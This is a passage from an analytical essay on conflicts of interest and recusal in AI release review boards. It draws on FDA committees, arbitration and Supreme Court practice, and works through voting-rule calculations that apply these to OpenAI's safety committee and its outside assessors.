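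#### The cost of excluding people

Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a study by James Cooper and Joseph Golec that questions whether strict conflict-of-interest rules are worth the loss of qualified members. An early version of their paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found little significant evidence that committee members voted in their financial interests. Members' expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted their votes better than their financial interests did. After Congress passed a law that in effect excluded members with financial ties, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose.

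The exclusions did not make the committees stricter, although many supporters of the law presumably wanted that. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as better drugs. Companies tend to hire people who know the subject, so a board that excludes everyone with ties to them may lose much of its expertise.

Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic about finding replacements, noting that in 7 of the 16 drug committees, members and consultants had conflicts at 20% or less of their attendances. But medicine has many more specialists than AI safety. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise would probably have crossed paths with the companies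 at some point.

### Loyalty to whoever made the appointment

A member may favour the side that chose her even if it does not pay her. Past arbitrations are poor evidence on this, because parties pick arbitrators they expect to agree with them. An arbitrator who sides with the party that appointed her may already have held the views that got her appointed.

Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev got around this problem in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017) with a survey experiment. They gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and randomly varied which side they were told had appointed them. Respondents tended to favour that side. Because the assignment was random, their earlier views could not explain the difference. No real money or reputation was at stake, though, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

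In a three-member tribunal, the biases of the two sides' nominees may partly cancel out. If the developer chose every member of a release review board, nothing would offset their bias. Financial rules alone would not solve this, because a member who owns no shares and accepts no fee could still feel some loyalty to the people who picked her.

### Applying the evidence to release review boards

Bias in one member's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes are close. If the other four members of a five-person board vote independently, and each is equally likely to approve or refuse, they will split two to two in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5%. If a connection to the developer raises the fifth member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the chance of approval rises by about 4 percentage points. If it raises her chance to 83%, as with the advisory-board members, the chance of approval rises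 by about 12 points.

These averages can hide cases in which financial ties decide the outcome. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers should stay on the market. People who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for everyone else. Without their votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Lurie and colleagues described the case, which fell outside the period of their study.

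The drug studies probably understate how much a large shareholding would change votes, because the FDA had removed some people with the largest stakes before they could vote. The studies also provide little evidence about institutional stakes, such as the OpenAI Foundation's holding in the company.

The reassuring result for people with ties to several companies may not apply to AI review boards either. Approving one company's drug can hurt a competitor, so a member with ties to both has opposing interests. AI developers compete too, but all of them might benefit if a board accepted weaker evidence of safety. A member who advised three developers could therefore be neutral between them and still favour release.

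Researchers could repeat these studies on a release review board only if the board also published its votes and its members' ties, and OpenAI has published neither for its committee.

### Are the outside assessors independent?

Assessors do not vote, but a board that relies on their reports can pick up their biases. Gentilini and colleagues found that members of the public with financial ties were consistently more likely to speak in favour of a drug at drug committee hearings, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This result was much clearer than the one for voting members. Companies had paid for some speakers to travel, so much of the difference may come from whom they chose to bring. A developer that chooses its own assessors could influence the evidence in the same way, without putting pressure on anyone.

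#### Who pays

METR, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, has disclosed that it gets access to unreleased models and some free computing power. It acknowledged that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. METR says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees and controls its own research methods. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. Under its new conflict policy, METR weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs.

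Anthropic's first embedded assessor was the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. Under the arbitrators' lists, a significant commercial relationship between an arbitrator's employer and one of the parties is a waivable red-list conflict. When NPR asked about the possible conflict, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the companies' press releases, which did not mention it.

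OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. According to thezvi, which cites The Information, Goodfire refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI may make another offer, and Goodfire's owners know it. California's ban on job negotiations during an audit does not obviously cover talks about selling the whole firm, although its broader ban on impaired independence might.

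#### Who chooses the people

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which of its employees the team may speak to. The magazine argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of its scope.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in who sees its source code and unreleased models. In arbitration, a party can challenge an arbitrator, but it has to give a reason, and someone else decides whether that reason is good enough. OpenAI could likewise reject an assessor's employee on stated security grounds and let a third party settle any dispute. A veto without reasons would let OpenAI remove the people most likely to find problems.

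#### Who controls publication

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to cut confidential information from its reports. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October argued that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that during his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni had asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised access like an employee's. thezvi reports that nobody had a good answer.

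OpenAI says it developed the procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting the independence of the work. It adds that norms for these assessments "have yet to be standardized". Because Apollo can explain the effect of any cuts, readers would know that something was missing and how much it mattered, but not what it was.

The critics also have ties. The fired researchers are in a dispute with their former employer, and Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The standards for arbitrators would require them to disclose these facts before judging the company. Here they are only giving evidence, and readers can check much of what they say against the published agreements.

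An assessor that needs access can also accept terms that weaken its work, even if nobody censors the report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators that includes questions about conflicts of interest. According to the standard, evaluators often need at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that outside evaluations should be legally required.

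A release review board has some bargaining power if its approval is binding. It could refuse to consider a report unless the assessor disclosed its funding, how much time it had and anyone the developer had kept off the team. It could also commission a second assessor that the developer had not chosen.

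## Recusal: who decides, and what happens to the empty seat

A member of a release review board who owns shares in a developer is poorly placed to judge whether the shares have affected her view of its model. The other members are not neutral either, because her withdrawal may decide the vote. Older institutions differ on who decides. A US Supreme Court justice rules on her own recusal, arbitrators in investment disputes rule on one another's, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, screens its outside advisers for conflicts before they meet.

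### From disclosure to the vote

Recusal starts with disclosure, and the shareholder should report her holding before she receives the developer's test results, since she cannot forget what she has read and could trade on it. A yearly declaration is not enough, because she might buy shares or start discussing a job with the developer a month later. Outside experts on FDA committees fill in a confidential financial form before each meeting, and staff compare it with the companies and products on the agenda.

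Once a member has disclosed her interests, someone has to apply the board's test to them. A fixed limit on the value of shares is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it cannot cover a friendship or a job she hopes to get. A board could use a limit for shares and a reasonable-person test for everything else.

If the shareholder has to step aside, the board must decide how much of the review she misses. She could receive no papers and leave the room, or she could answer her colleagues' questions and then leave, as conflicted members of research ethics boards may. She could also join the whole discussion and lose only her vote, but a biosecurity specialist who persuades two colleagues influences the result more than she would have by voting.

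Publishing a short reason for each recusal, such as "owns shares in the developer", lets outsiders check whether the board treats similar cases alike. The board should also publish its reasons when it rejects a recusal request, since people are more likely to dispute those decisions. Some details can stay private, for instance when the conflict comes from a relative's job.

A recused member's seat can stay empty or go to an alternate. If it stays empty, the charter has to specify whether she still counts towards the quorum. Delaware corporate law has long allowed companies to count directors who have an interest in a deal towards the quorum when the board votes on it. An American research ethics board stops counting a recused member once she leaves the room. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but OpenAI has not published which approach its Safety and Security Committee takes.

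### A justice decides for herself

The US Supreme Court adopted its first written code of conduct in November 2023. Under the code, a justice should step aside if her "impartiality might reasonably be questioned", meaning that an unbiased and reasonable person who knew all the relevant circumstances would doubt that she could be fair. The code also gives her "an obligation to sit unless disqualified". A federal statute covering all federal judges has a similar test but makes recusal mandatory.

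The commentary published with the code confirms that individual justices, not the Court as a whole, decide on their own recusal. The main criticism is that each justice therefore judges her own case, with no procedure for complaints and no penalty for a wrong decision. In 2004 the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked Justice Antonin Scalia to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney because the two men had gone duck hunting together while the case was pending. Scalia refused in a public 21-page memorandum, and nobody could overrule him.

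The justices defended this arrangement in an April 2023 statement. They argued that if the Court reviewed its members' recusals, it could affect the outcome of a case by choosing who took part. They also noted that nobody can replace a missing justice.

The worry about letting colleagues choose who takes part applies even more to a small release review board. By the time someone challenges the shareholder, the other four probably know how she would vote. If they are split two to two on the model, their ruling on her recusal could decide the release. This doesn't justify letting her decide, though, because someone outside the board could rule before the members discuss the model. In 2024, Justice Elena Kagan similarly suggested that a committee of respected judges could enforce the Supreme Court's code.

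### The other arbitrators decide

At ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, a party can ask to disqualify an arbitrator under Article 57 of the ICSID Convention. The party must point to a fact "indicating a manifest lack of the qualities" required of arbitrators, which include being reliable enough "to exercise independent judgment". This test is harder to meet than the "justifiable doubts" test in the International Bar Association's guidelines.

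Under Article 58 of the ICSID Convention, the other arbitrators decide a challenge to a member of the tribunal. If they split evenly, the decision goes to the Chairman of ICSID's Administrative Council, who is the president of the World Bank. The Chairman also decides challenges to a sole arbitrator or to most of the tribunal.

When an investor challenges the arbitrator whom the government appointed to a three-member tribunal, the investor's own nominee and the tribunal's president rule on the challenge. Critics usually say that arbitrators protect colleagues with whom they may work again and who may one day rule on a challenge to them. Successful challenges are rare, even though evidence that arbitrators lean towards whoever appointed them suggests that the investor's nominee might be too willing to uphold one. In *Caratube v. Kazakhstan* (2014), however, two arbitrators removed a colleague,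 Bruno Boesch, who had sat in a closely related case against the same government.

ICSID's rules also limit the use of challenges to delay a case. Since 2022, a party has had 21 days after learning the facts to make a challenge. Once the written arguments are in, the arbitrators or the Chairman must use their best efforts to decide within 30 days. The case stops in the meantime unless both parties agree to continue. If the challenge succeeds, the party that chose the removed arbitrator normally chooses the replacement. But if a party's nominee resigns without the tribunal's consent, the Chairman chooses instead, so the party gains less by getting its nominee to quit partway through.

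A release review board could copy Article 58 almost unchanged. When four members rule on whether a fifth must step aside, they can tie, so the board needs someone to break ties over recusal, even if its charter lets no one break ties over a release. That person would not need to see the model's test results.

### The regulator screens its advisers

The FDA tries to resolve conflicts before a committee meets. It can waive the federal ban on advisers with a financial interest if it certifies that "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". It must publish these waivers, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. If it excludes someone, it can appoint a temporary voting member with similar expertise.

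Early screening makes it harder to remove someone because of her vote, since she has not yet heard the evidence or taken a position. It also leaves time to find a substitute. But the FDA wants its meetings to go ahead, which gives it a reason to grant waivers. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 but dropped the limit in 2012.

A developer that screened the members of its own review board for conflicts of interest would have two reasons to be lenient, because it wants the board to meet and to reach a particular result.

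| Body | Who decides | Test | Reasons | The empty seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | The justice herself | Whether a reasonable person would doubt her fairness | Optional | Stays empty |
| ICSID | The other arbitrators, or the Chairman if they split evenly | Manifest lack of a required quality, such as independent judgment | Written decision | Goes to a new arbitrator |
| FDA | The agency, in advance | A financial interest, then whether the need for the adviser outweighs it | Published for waivers | The agency may appoint a temporary member |

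### Paul Christiano's two roles

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, he remained an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

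The words "as a Senior Technical Advisor" limit the recusal to his government role, so he can still vote on OpenAI's releases as a member of the committee. Without those words, the recusal would have barred him from everything the committee does.

News reports described the arrangement differently. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government job in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left the centre but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department. It also described a narrower recusal, covering government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, called him a current adviser to the government. OpenAI's wording is the most direct evidence of the terms, but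 it comes from only one side, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have commented publicly.

OpenAI did not explain why the recusal extends to other companies' models. One likely reason is the federal conflict law that also applies to FDA advisers. It covers the financial interests of a government employee and of any organisation the employee serves as a director. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a bad government test result for a rival's model could make that stake more valuable.

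#### What the government loses

The recusal keeps Christiano from doing the work the government hired him to do. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce made him head of AI safety at the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Axios (2024) reported that his job was to design and conduct tests of the most advanced models that raised national security concerns. The institute then made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, these agreements also included plans to suggest safety improvements to the companies' models. Under the terms OpenAI announced, he can no longer help evaluate models from those companies or anyone else.

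The centre, whose new name is built around the term "super intelligence", is badly placed to replace Christiano. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it had lost staff and had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. These problems, which Christiano's recusal did not cause, make the loss of an experienced evaluator more serious.

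He could still advise on standards, or on research that does not involve testing a particular model. This may justify keeping both roles if the centre has enough such work for him, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe how much it has. He dealt with an earlier conflict by resigning. According to Financial News, he gave up his position with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust when he joined the government in 2024. A body loses more when a member resigns than when he recuses himself, but outsiders can verify a resignation more easily.

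#### What the recusal leaves open

The recusal protects government tests from Christiano's loyalty to OpenAI, but it does not stop his government work from affecting his votes at OpenAI. He may know confidential facts about rivals' models or about how the government tests OpenAI's. Federal law punishes officials who disclose trade secrets, but he could obey it and still let what he knows influence his votes.

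Political pressure is another possibility. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the White House wanted a model released or held back, it could pressure an adviser who also votes on OpenAI's releases. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Christiano also has a tie to METR, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded and, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, still runs. If METR's findings contradicted management's, he would be judging the work of an organisation that began inside his own. He should disclose this tie in each case, but it would hardly justify removing him from every review that uses METR's evidence.

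#### What each side said

The OpenAI Foundation presented Christiano's government experience as a qualification. Its announcement mentioned his work under two administrations and called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. The recusal appeared only in one sentence in the footnote.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) does not mention his government job or the recusal. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The recusal is hard to judge by that standard, because outsiders would need to know who took part in each government evaluation, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

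Financial News reported suspicions that AI companies were recruiting officials to influence regulation. Christiano's recusal partly addresses this concern, because he cannot influence a government test of OpenAI's models while he sits on the company's committee. But other officials may now hope for a similar appointment, and his recusal does not stop them from treating OpenAI leniently.

### The case for strict recusal

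A strict rule would remove a member from the whole review whenever a reasonable person could doubt her impartiality. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. A conflict of interest can bias a member's judgment without her noticing.
2. Nobody can measure the bias in a particular case, so the board cannot correct for it.
3. A biased vote could cause a harmful release, and even an honest vote does some damage if people have good reason to distrust it.
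4. The other members, with a replacement if necessary, can judge the model about as well without her.

The studies of drug committees give the first premise some support, although they found large differences in votes only for certain ties. The second is hard to dispute. The third is strongest when the board's decision is binding, because a company can ignore biased advice. Supporters of strict rules tend to overlook that a board can also approve a harmful model because the only member who would have spotted the problem was recused. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise.

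#### Few experts have no ties

People often learn how frontier models work by working for the companies that make them. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the government's testing centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and who resigned after a few months. An official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed Burns's removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The department did not cite a conflict of interest, but a strict rule on past employment would also have excluded Burns.

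If four in five qualified people have a disqualifying conflict of interest, recruiting five board members and two alternates requires finding about 35 qualified people, and all seven without a conflict have to accept.

Alternates can help if the board recruits them from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or nuclear safety, and gives them time to learn the subject. The board should fix the order in which they serve before any case begins, so that the remaining members cannot pick a substitute whose vote they can predict. In 2010 Senator Patrick Leahy proposed letting retired justices replace recused members of the Supreme Court. Congress did not adopt the idea, which would have allowed this kind of selection because the active justices would have voted on the replacement.

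A waiver makes more sense when the member's tie is small and her knowledge is rare. Someone other than the developer should decide whether to grant it, and the published waiver should explain what expertise the board needed and how it looked for someone else. Otherwise waivers could become routine, since keeping the conflicted member is easier than finding a replacement.

The board could also hear from a conflicted expert without giving her a vote. OpenAI's embedded assessors are already in roughly this position on release decisions. The board would still benefit from the expert's knowledge, though her testimony may be biased. If she testified in writing, a second expert could check her claims.

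Witnesses also need enough access to report something useful. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before it can talk substantively with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's advance approval. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A board that replaced an expert member with testimony gathered under such limits might lose more knowledge than it expected.

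#### Challenges can remove opponents

A developer could use a strict recusal rule to remove the member most likely to vote against it. Christiano would be an obvious target. In his statement he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. According to Antena 3, he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. A developer might argue that someone with these views has already decided against its next model.

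But these are general opinions, not a judgment on a particular model, and Christiano also wrote that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cement Institute* (1948). A cement company wanted to disqualify the whole commission because the commission had already concluded, in reports to Congress and the president, that the industry's pricing system was illegal. The Court held that forming a view through earlier investigations did not show that the commissioners' minds were closed. It added that disqualifying them would have left nobody able to hear the case.

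A board can discourage tactical challenges to its members by requiring them early, with evidence, and by having an outsider rule on them. It also has to decide whether to pause the review until the ruling, as ICSID does. A pause helps people who want a delay if the release is on hold until the board decides. If the release instead goes ahead by default at a deadline, the board should pause the deadline so that the challenge doesn't use up review time, but let assessors keep testing.

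If only the developer can challenge a member for a conflict of interest, it will challenge sceptics and leave friendly members alone. The charter could give the same right to someone who represents the public, such as a state attorney general.

#### When everyone has a conflict

If a strict rule excludes so many members that nobody can decide, the rule of necessity may let some of them return. The classic American case is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued over their own pay. The Supreme Court decided the case even though every federal judge, including the justices, had a financial interest in the outcome. The Court traced the rule to England in 1430, when the chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party because nobody else had the authority. The Supreme Court's 2023 code of conduct keeps the rule.

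Some American states limit how much influence the doctrine gives back to conflicted members. In Oregon, a public official with a conflict may vote if the board would otherwise lack the minimum number of votes to act, but may not take part in the discussion. In California, a public board without enough unconflicted members for a quorum can draw lots to bring back just enough conflicted members to reach one. The draw prevents the board from choosing the conflicted members who suit the majority.

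The doctrine of necessity is harder to justify for a release review board, because somebody else can usually take the seat. If the default is to hold the release, the board can wait for alternates. The case for the doctrine is stronger when the default is to release, since conflicted members might then be the only people who could stop the release.

The rule of necessity also gives the developer a reason to appoint members with conflicts. If the developer fills a board with its own shareholders, a strict recusal rule would bar them all from voting, but the rule of necessity might let them vote anyway. OpenAI's committee has a milder version of this problem. If a seat on the company's board counted as a disqualifying conflict, three of the committee's probable five members would have to withdraw from every release decision.

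A board that needs the rule of necessity for an emergency could restrict it to votes against the conflicted member's interest. A member who owns shares in the developer could then vote to hold a model back, which might cost her money, but not to release it. A member who owns shares in a rival company could not vote either way, because either vote could serve her interest.

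## How recusal, board size and tie rules interact: a worked example

As a calculation for the five-member board shows, recusing a biased member can make a release review board much less likely to release a dangerous model, or it can make no difference, depending on the tie rule.

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe. Each board member judges it independently, is right 70% of the time, and votes accordingly. A majority of those voting decides. The 70% figure is arbitrary, so the results are illustrations, not estimates of how real boards perform.

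### Five members, four or three

These are the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which assumes that voters err independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. A majority then becomes more reliable as an odd-numbered group grows, and it approaches certainty in very large groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable.

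A majority of five is right if at least three members are right. There are ten ways to pick three members out of five, so exactly three are right 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 30.9% of the time. Exactly four are right 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 36.0% of the time, and all five are right 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of the time. In total, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

If the member who owns shares in the developer steps aside, four remain.

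| Members who are right | Calculation | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.7⁴ | 24.0% | Right |
| Three | 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 | 41.2% | Right |
| Two | 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² | 26.5% | Tie |
| One | 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ | 7.6% | Wrong |
| None | 0.3⁴ | 0.8% | Wrong |

The four are therefore right 65.2% of the time, wrong 8.4% and tied 26.5%, after rounding. If a fair coin settles the ties, the board gets half of them right and is right 78.4% of the time overall. A board of three is also right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

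Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general rule that, with fair tie-breaking, a panel with an even number of members is exactly as reliable as a panel with one fewer. A fourth member can affect the result only by turning a two–one vote into a tie. She does this to a correct majority 13.2% of the time (0.441 × 0.3) and to a mistaken one equally often (0.189 × 0.7), so the gains and losses cancel. If a coin toss decides ties, a five-member board therefore loses as much accuracy when one member is recused as when two are.

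A tie also gives no evidence about whether the model is safe. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2002) discusses a formula of Condorcet's in which a verdict's reliability depends on the members' competence and the margin between the two sides, not on how many people voted. If safe and unsafe models were equally likely before the vote, they are still equally likely after a two–two tie. A three–two decision is right 70% of the time, no better than one member's opinion, while a four–one decision is right about 93% of the time. Even on this idealized board, 44% of votes would split three–two.

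### A member who always votes to release

Now suppose the shareholder votes to release every model, and the model under review is unsafe. If she votes, the board releases it when at least two of the other four members are mistaken, which has a probability of 0.2646 + 0.0756 + 0.0081 = 34.8%.

If she steps aside, two mistaken votes out of four make a tie. Under a hold default, the model stays unreleased unless three members are mistaken, so the risk falls to 8.4%. Under a release default, two mistaken votes are still enough and the risk stays at 34.8%, because the default has the same effect as the vote she would have cast.

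The same method gives the chance that the board wrongly holds back a safe model.

| The shareholder's seat | Unsafe model released | Safe model held back |
|---|---|---|
| She votes | 34.8% | 8.4% |
| Recused, release default | 34.8% | 8.4% |
| Recused, coin toss on ties | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Recused, unbiased alternate votes | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Recused, hold default | 8.4% | 34.8% |

Readers need to know the tie rule to judge a recusal rule. Depending on how the board resolves ties, excluding shareholders could cut the risk of an unsafe release by three quarters or leave it unchanged.

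If 5 of 100 models are unsafe, recusal with a hold default prevents about 1.3 unsafe releases but wrongly holds about 25 more safe models. This is worthwhile if a wrongful release is more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold, which is also the threshold for choosing a hold default. Using an alternate leads to fewer total mistakes than the hold default when safe and unsafe models are equally common, but it lets through about twice as many unsafe models.

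The results reverse for a campaigner who always votes to hold. While she votes, the board releases an unsafe model 8.4% of the time and holds back a safe one 34.8% of the time. Recusing her under a hold default changes neither figure. Under a release default, recusing her raises the chance of an unsafe release to 34.8%. A developer could therefore roughly quadruple that chance by getting her recused, without persuading anyone that its model was safe.

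### Milder bias and better alternates

Few members would vote the same way regardless of the evidence. The fifth vote matters only when the other four are tied, so the chance of releasing an unsafe model is

8.4% + 26.5% × (the chance that the fifth member votes to release it).

An unbiased member votes to release an unsafe model 30% of the time. If all members are unbiased, the board's risk of releasing one is 16.3%. If a small financial interest raises one member's rate to 40%, the board's risk rises to 19.0%. Recusing her would raise it to 34.8% if tied votes default to release. On this board, recusal with a release default can never reduce the risk of an unsafe release, and it increases the risk most when the excluded member was nearly impartial.

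By the same formula, an alternate who knew nothing about AI and guessed would do no better than the coin. A conflicted expert might do better than an ordinary alternate. If she would wrongly approve 10% of unsafe models without the conflict and 20% with it, the board's risk is 13.7% with her vote and 16.3% with the alternate's. This is the strongest argument for a waiver, though a real board could not measure her bias so exactly.

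A larger board reduces the effect of one biased vote. On a board of seven, a member who always votes to release gives an unsafe model a 25.6% chance of release, compared with 34.8% on a board of five. If she steps aside, the other six tie 18.5% of the time. Under the release default, the model is still as likely to be released as if she had voted. The hold default wrongly holds back 25.6% of safe models, down from 34.8% on a board of five.

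### When an empty seat counts as a vote against

Suppose two of the five members have conflicts and nobody replaces them. If the charter requires a majority of those voting, two of the remaining three can approve a release, and a safe model is approved 78.4% of the time. If it requires an absolute majority, approval still takes three votes, so all three must agree, and a safe model is approved 34.3% of the time (0.7³).

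Under this rule, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against release, as does an abstention. The rule cuts the chance of approving an unsafe model from 21.6% to 0.3³ = 2.7%, but this protection depends on the number of empty seats, which has nothing to do with the model. With one recusal, the two rules give the same result, because a majority of four is also three. With three recusals, too few members remain to approve any release.

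If the charter instead requires an absolute majority to *block* a release, each recusal helps the developer. With two members recused, the other three must all vote to block, and the board fails to block an unsafe model 65.7% of the time. A board can avoid both distortions by replacing recused members with alternates or by basing the majority only on members eligible to vote on that release.

### Members who rely on the same evidence

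The least realistic assumption is that members make their mistakes independently. A secret ballot does not ensure this, because voters who never confer can still read the same misleading report. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels work from one shared body of evidence. A release review board does the same when it depends on the developer's test results.

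Suppose that the evidence is sound for 80% of models and misleading for 20%. Members are right 80% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but a majority of five is right 78.6% of the time instead of 83.7%. Enlarging the board would never raise this much above 80%, because the majority on a large board is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading.

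The hold default also protects less when the same report can mislead every member. After the shareholder's recusal, at least three of the four remaining members approve an unsafe model 2.7% of the time if the evidence is sound and 65.2% if it is misleading. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 65.2% = 15.2%, almost twice the 8.4% for independent members. Members misled by the same report tend to agree, so the board ties less often (17.6% of the time instead of 26.5%) and the default applies less often. About six in seven of the unsafe releases come from misleading evidence. Better evidence, for instance from an assessor the developer did not choose, would prevent more of them than any change to the voting rule.

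Real ties may also be rarer than the simple model implies. Black and Epstein (2005), in *Recusals and the "Problem" of an Equally Divided Supreme Court*, found that 49 of 599 US Supreme Court cases with one recusal ended in a tie, or 8.2%. Eight independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would tie in 13.6% of cases. The gap could arise because justices share evidence and legal training, which makes their votes less independent. It could also arise because the cases are easier than the model assumes, since eight independent voters who were each right about 76% of the time would tie in roughly 8% of cases.

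Experts who trained at the same few AI companies might share blind spots even if they had different evidence. AI systems are an extreme comparison. Sasahara and colleagues cite an audit in which nine AI models judging other models' answers were worth only about two independent votes. When errors are almost perfectly correlated, any voting threshold gives nearly the same result as asking one member, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026).

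Correlated errors do not always make a majority vote less accurate, though, because the effect depends on the pattern of shared mistakes as well as their number. Sasahara and colleagues describe a panel of three in which all members are right 50% of the time, exactly two are right 30% of the time, and all are wrong 20% of the time. Each member is right 70% of the time and their errors are correlated, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than with three independent members of the same accuracy.

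### Members who vote strategically

Members may also vote against their own judgment, even if they all want the right outcome. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. The equivalent here is a charter that requires all five members to approve a release.

If everyone votes honestly, this board releases only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.2% of unsafe models. But the vote of a member who privately thinks the model is unsafe matters only if the other four all vote to release it. If they are honest, four members think the model is safe and only she thinks it is unsafe. Starting from even odds, the odds that the model is safe are then (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If she considers releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one equally bad, she should vote to release.

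If everyone reasoned this way and always voted to release, she would learn nothing from the other votes, so she would have no reason to defer to them. The stable result is that members who think the model is unsafe vote to release it 58.3% of the time. Each member then votes to release an unsafe model with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.583 = 0.708, and all five do so 17.8% of the time. The board also holds back almost half of all safe models. If members voted honestly under simple majority rule, the board would make each mistake only 16.3% of the time, so unanimity does worse on both counts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that wrongful convictions can increase with the size of the jury, and on these assumptions a unanimous board of nine would release an unsafe model 20% of the time.

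The result depends on how members weigh a wrongful release against a wrongful hold. If the doubter thinks the release is more than 12.7 times as bad, she has no reason to switch her vote, and the unanimity rule gives the protection its drafters wanted. Members of a release review board may well hold that view.

There is some evidence that people vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put volunteers in groups of three or six and gave each person a private clue. Under the unanimity rule, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own clue pointed to innocence, though the groups' decisions did not all match the theory. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds to the theory by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that discussion before a vote can make strategic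 voting less likely.

The encyclopedia adds that in large groups a single vote so rarely decides the outcome that even a slight preference for honesty should lead people to vote honestly. This argument is weaker for a board of five, where one vote decides 26.5% of cases under simple majority. Requiring written reasons may do more to keep members honest, since a member who votes to release a model she thinks is unsafe would have to justify her vote.

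## How a board should be appointed, paid and protected: the competing positions

The calculations for the five-member board treated its members' competence and bias as given. On a real board, both depend on who appoints the members, who pays them and who can remove them. Writers on AI oversight disagree about all three, and some doubt that outsiders should be able to block a release at all.

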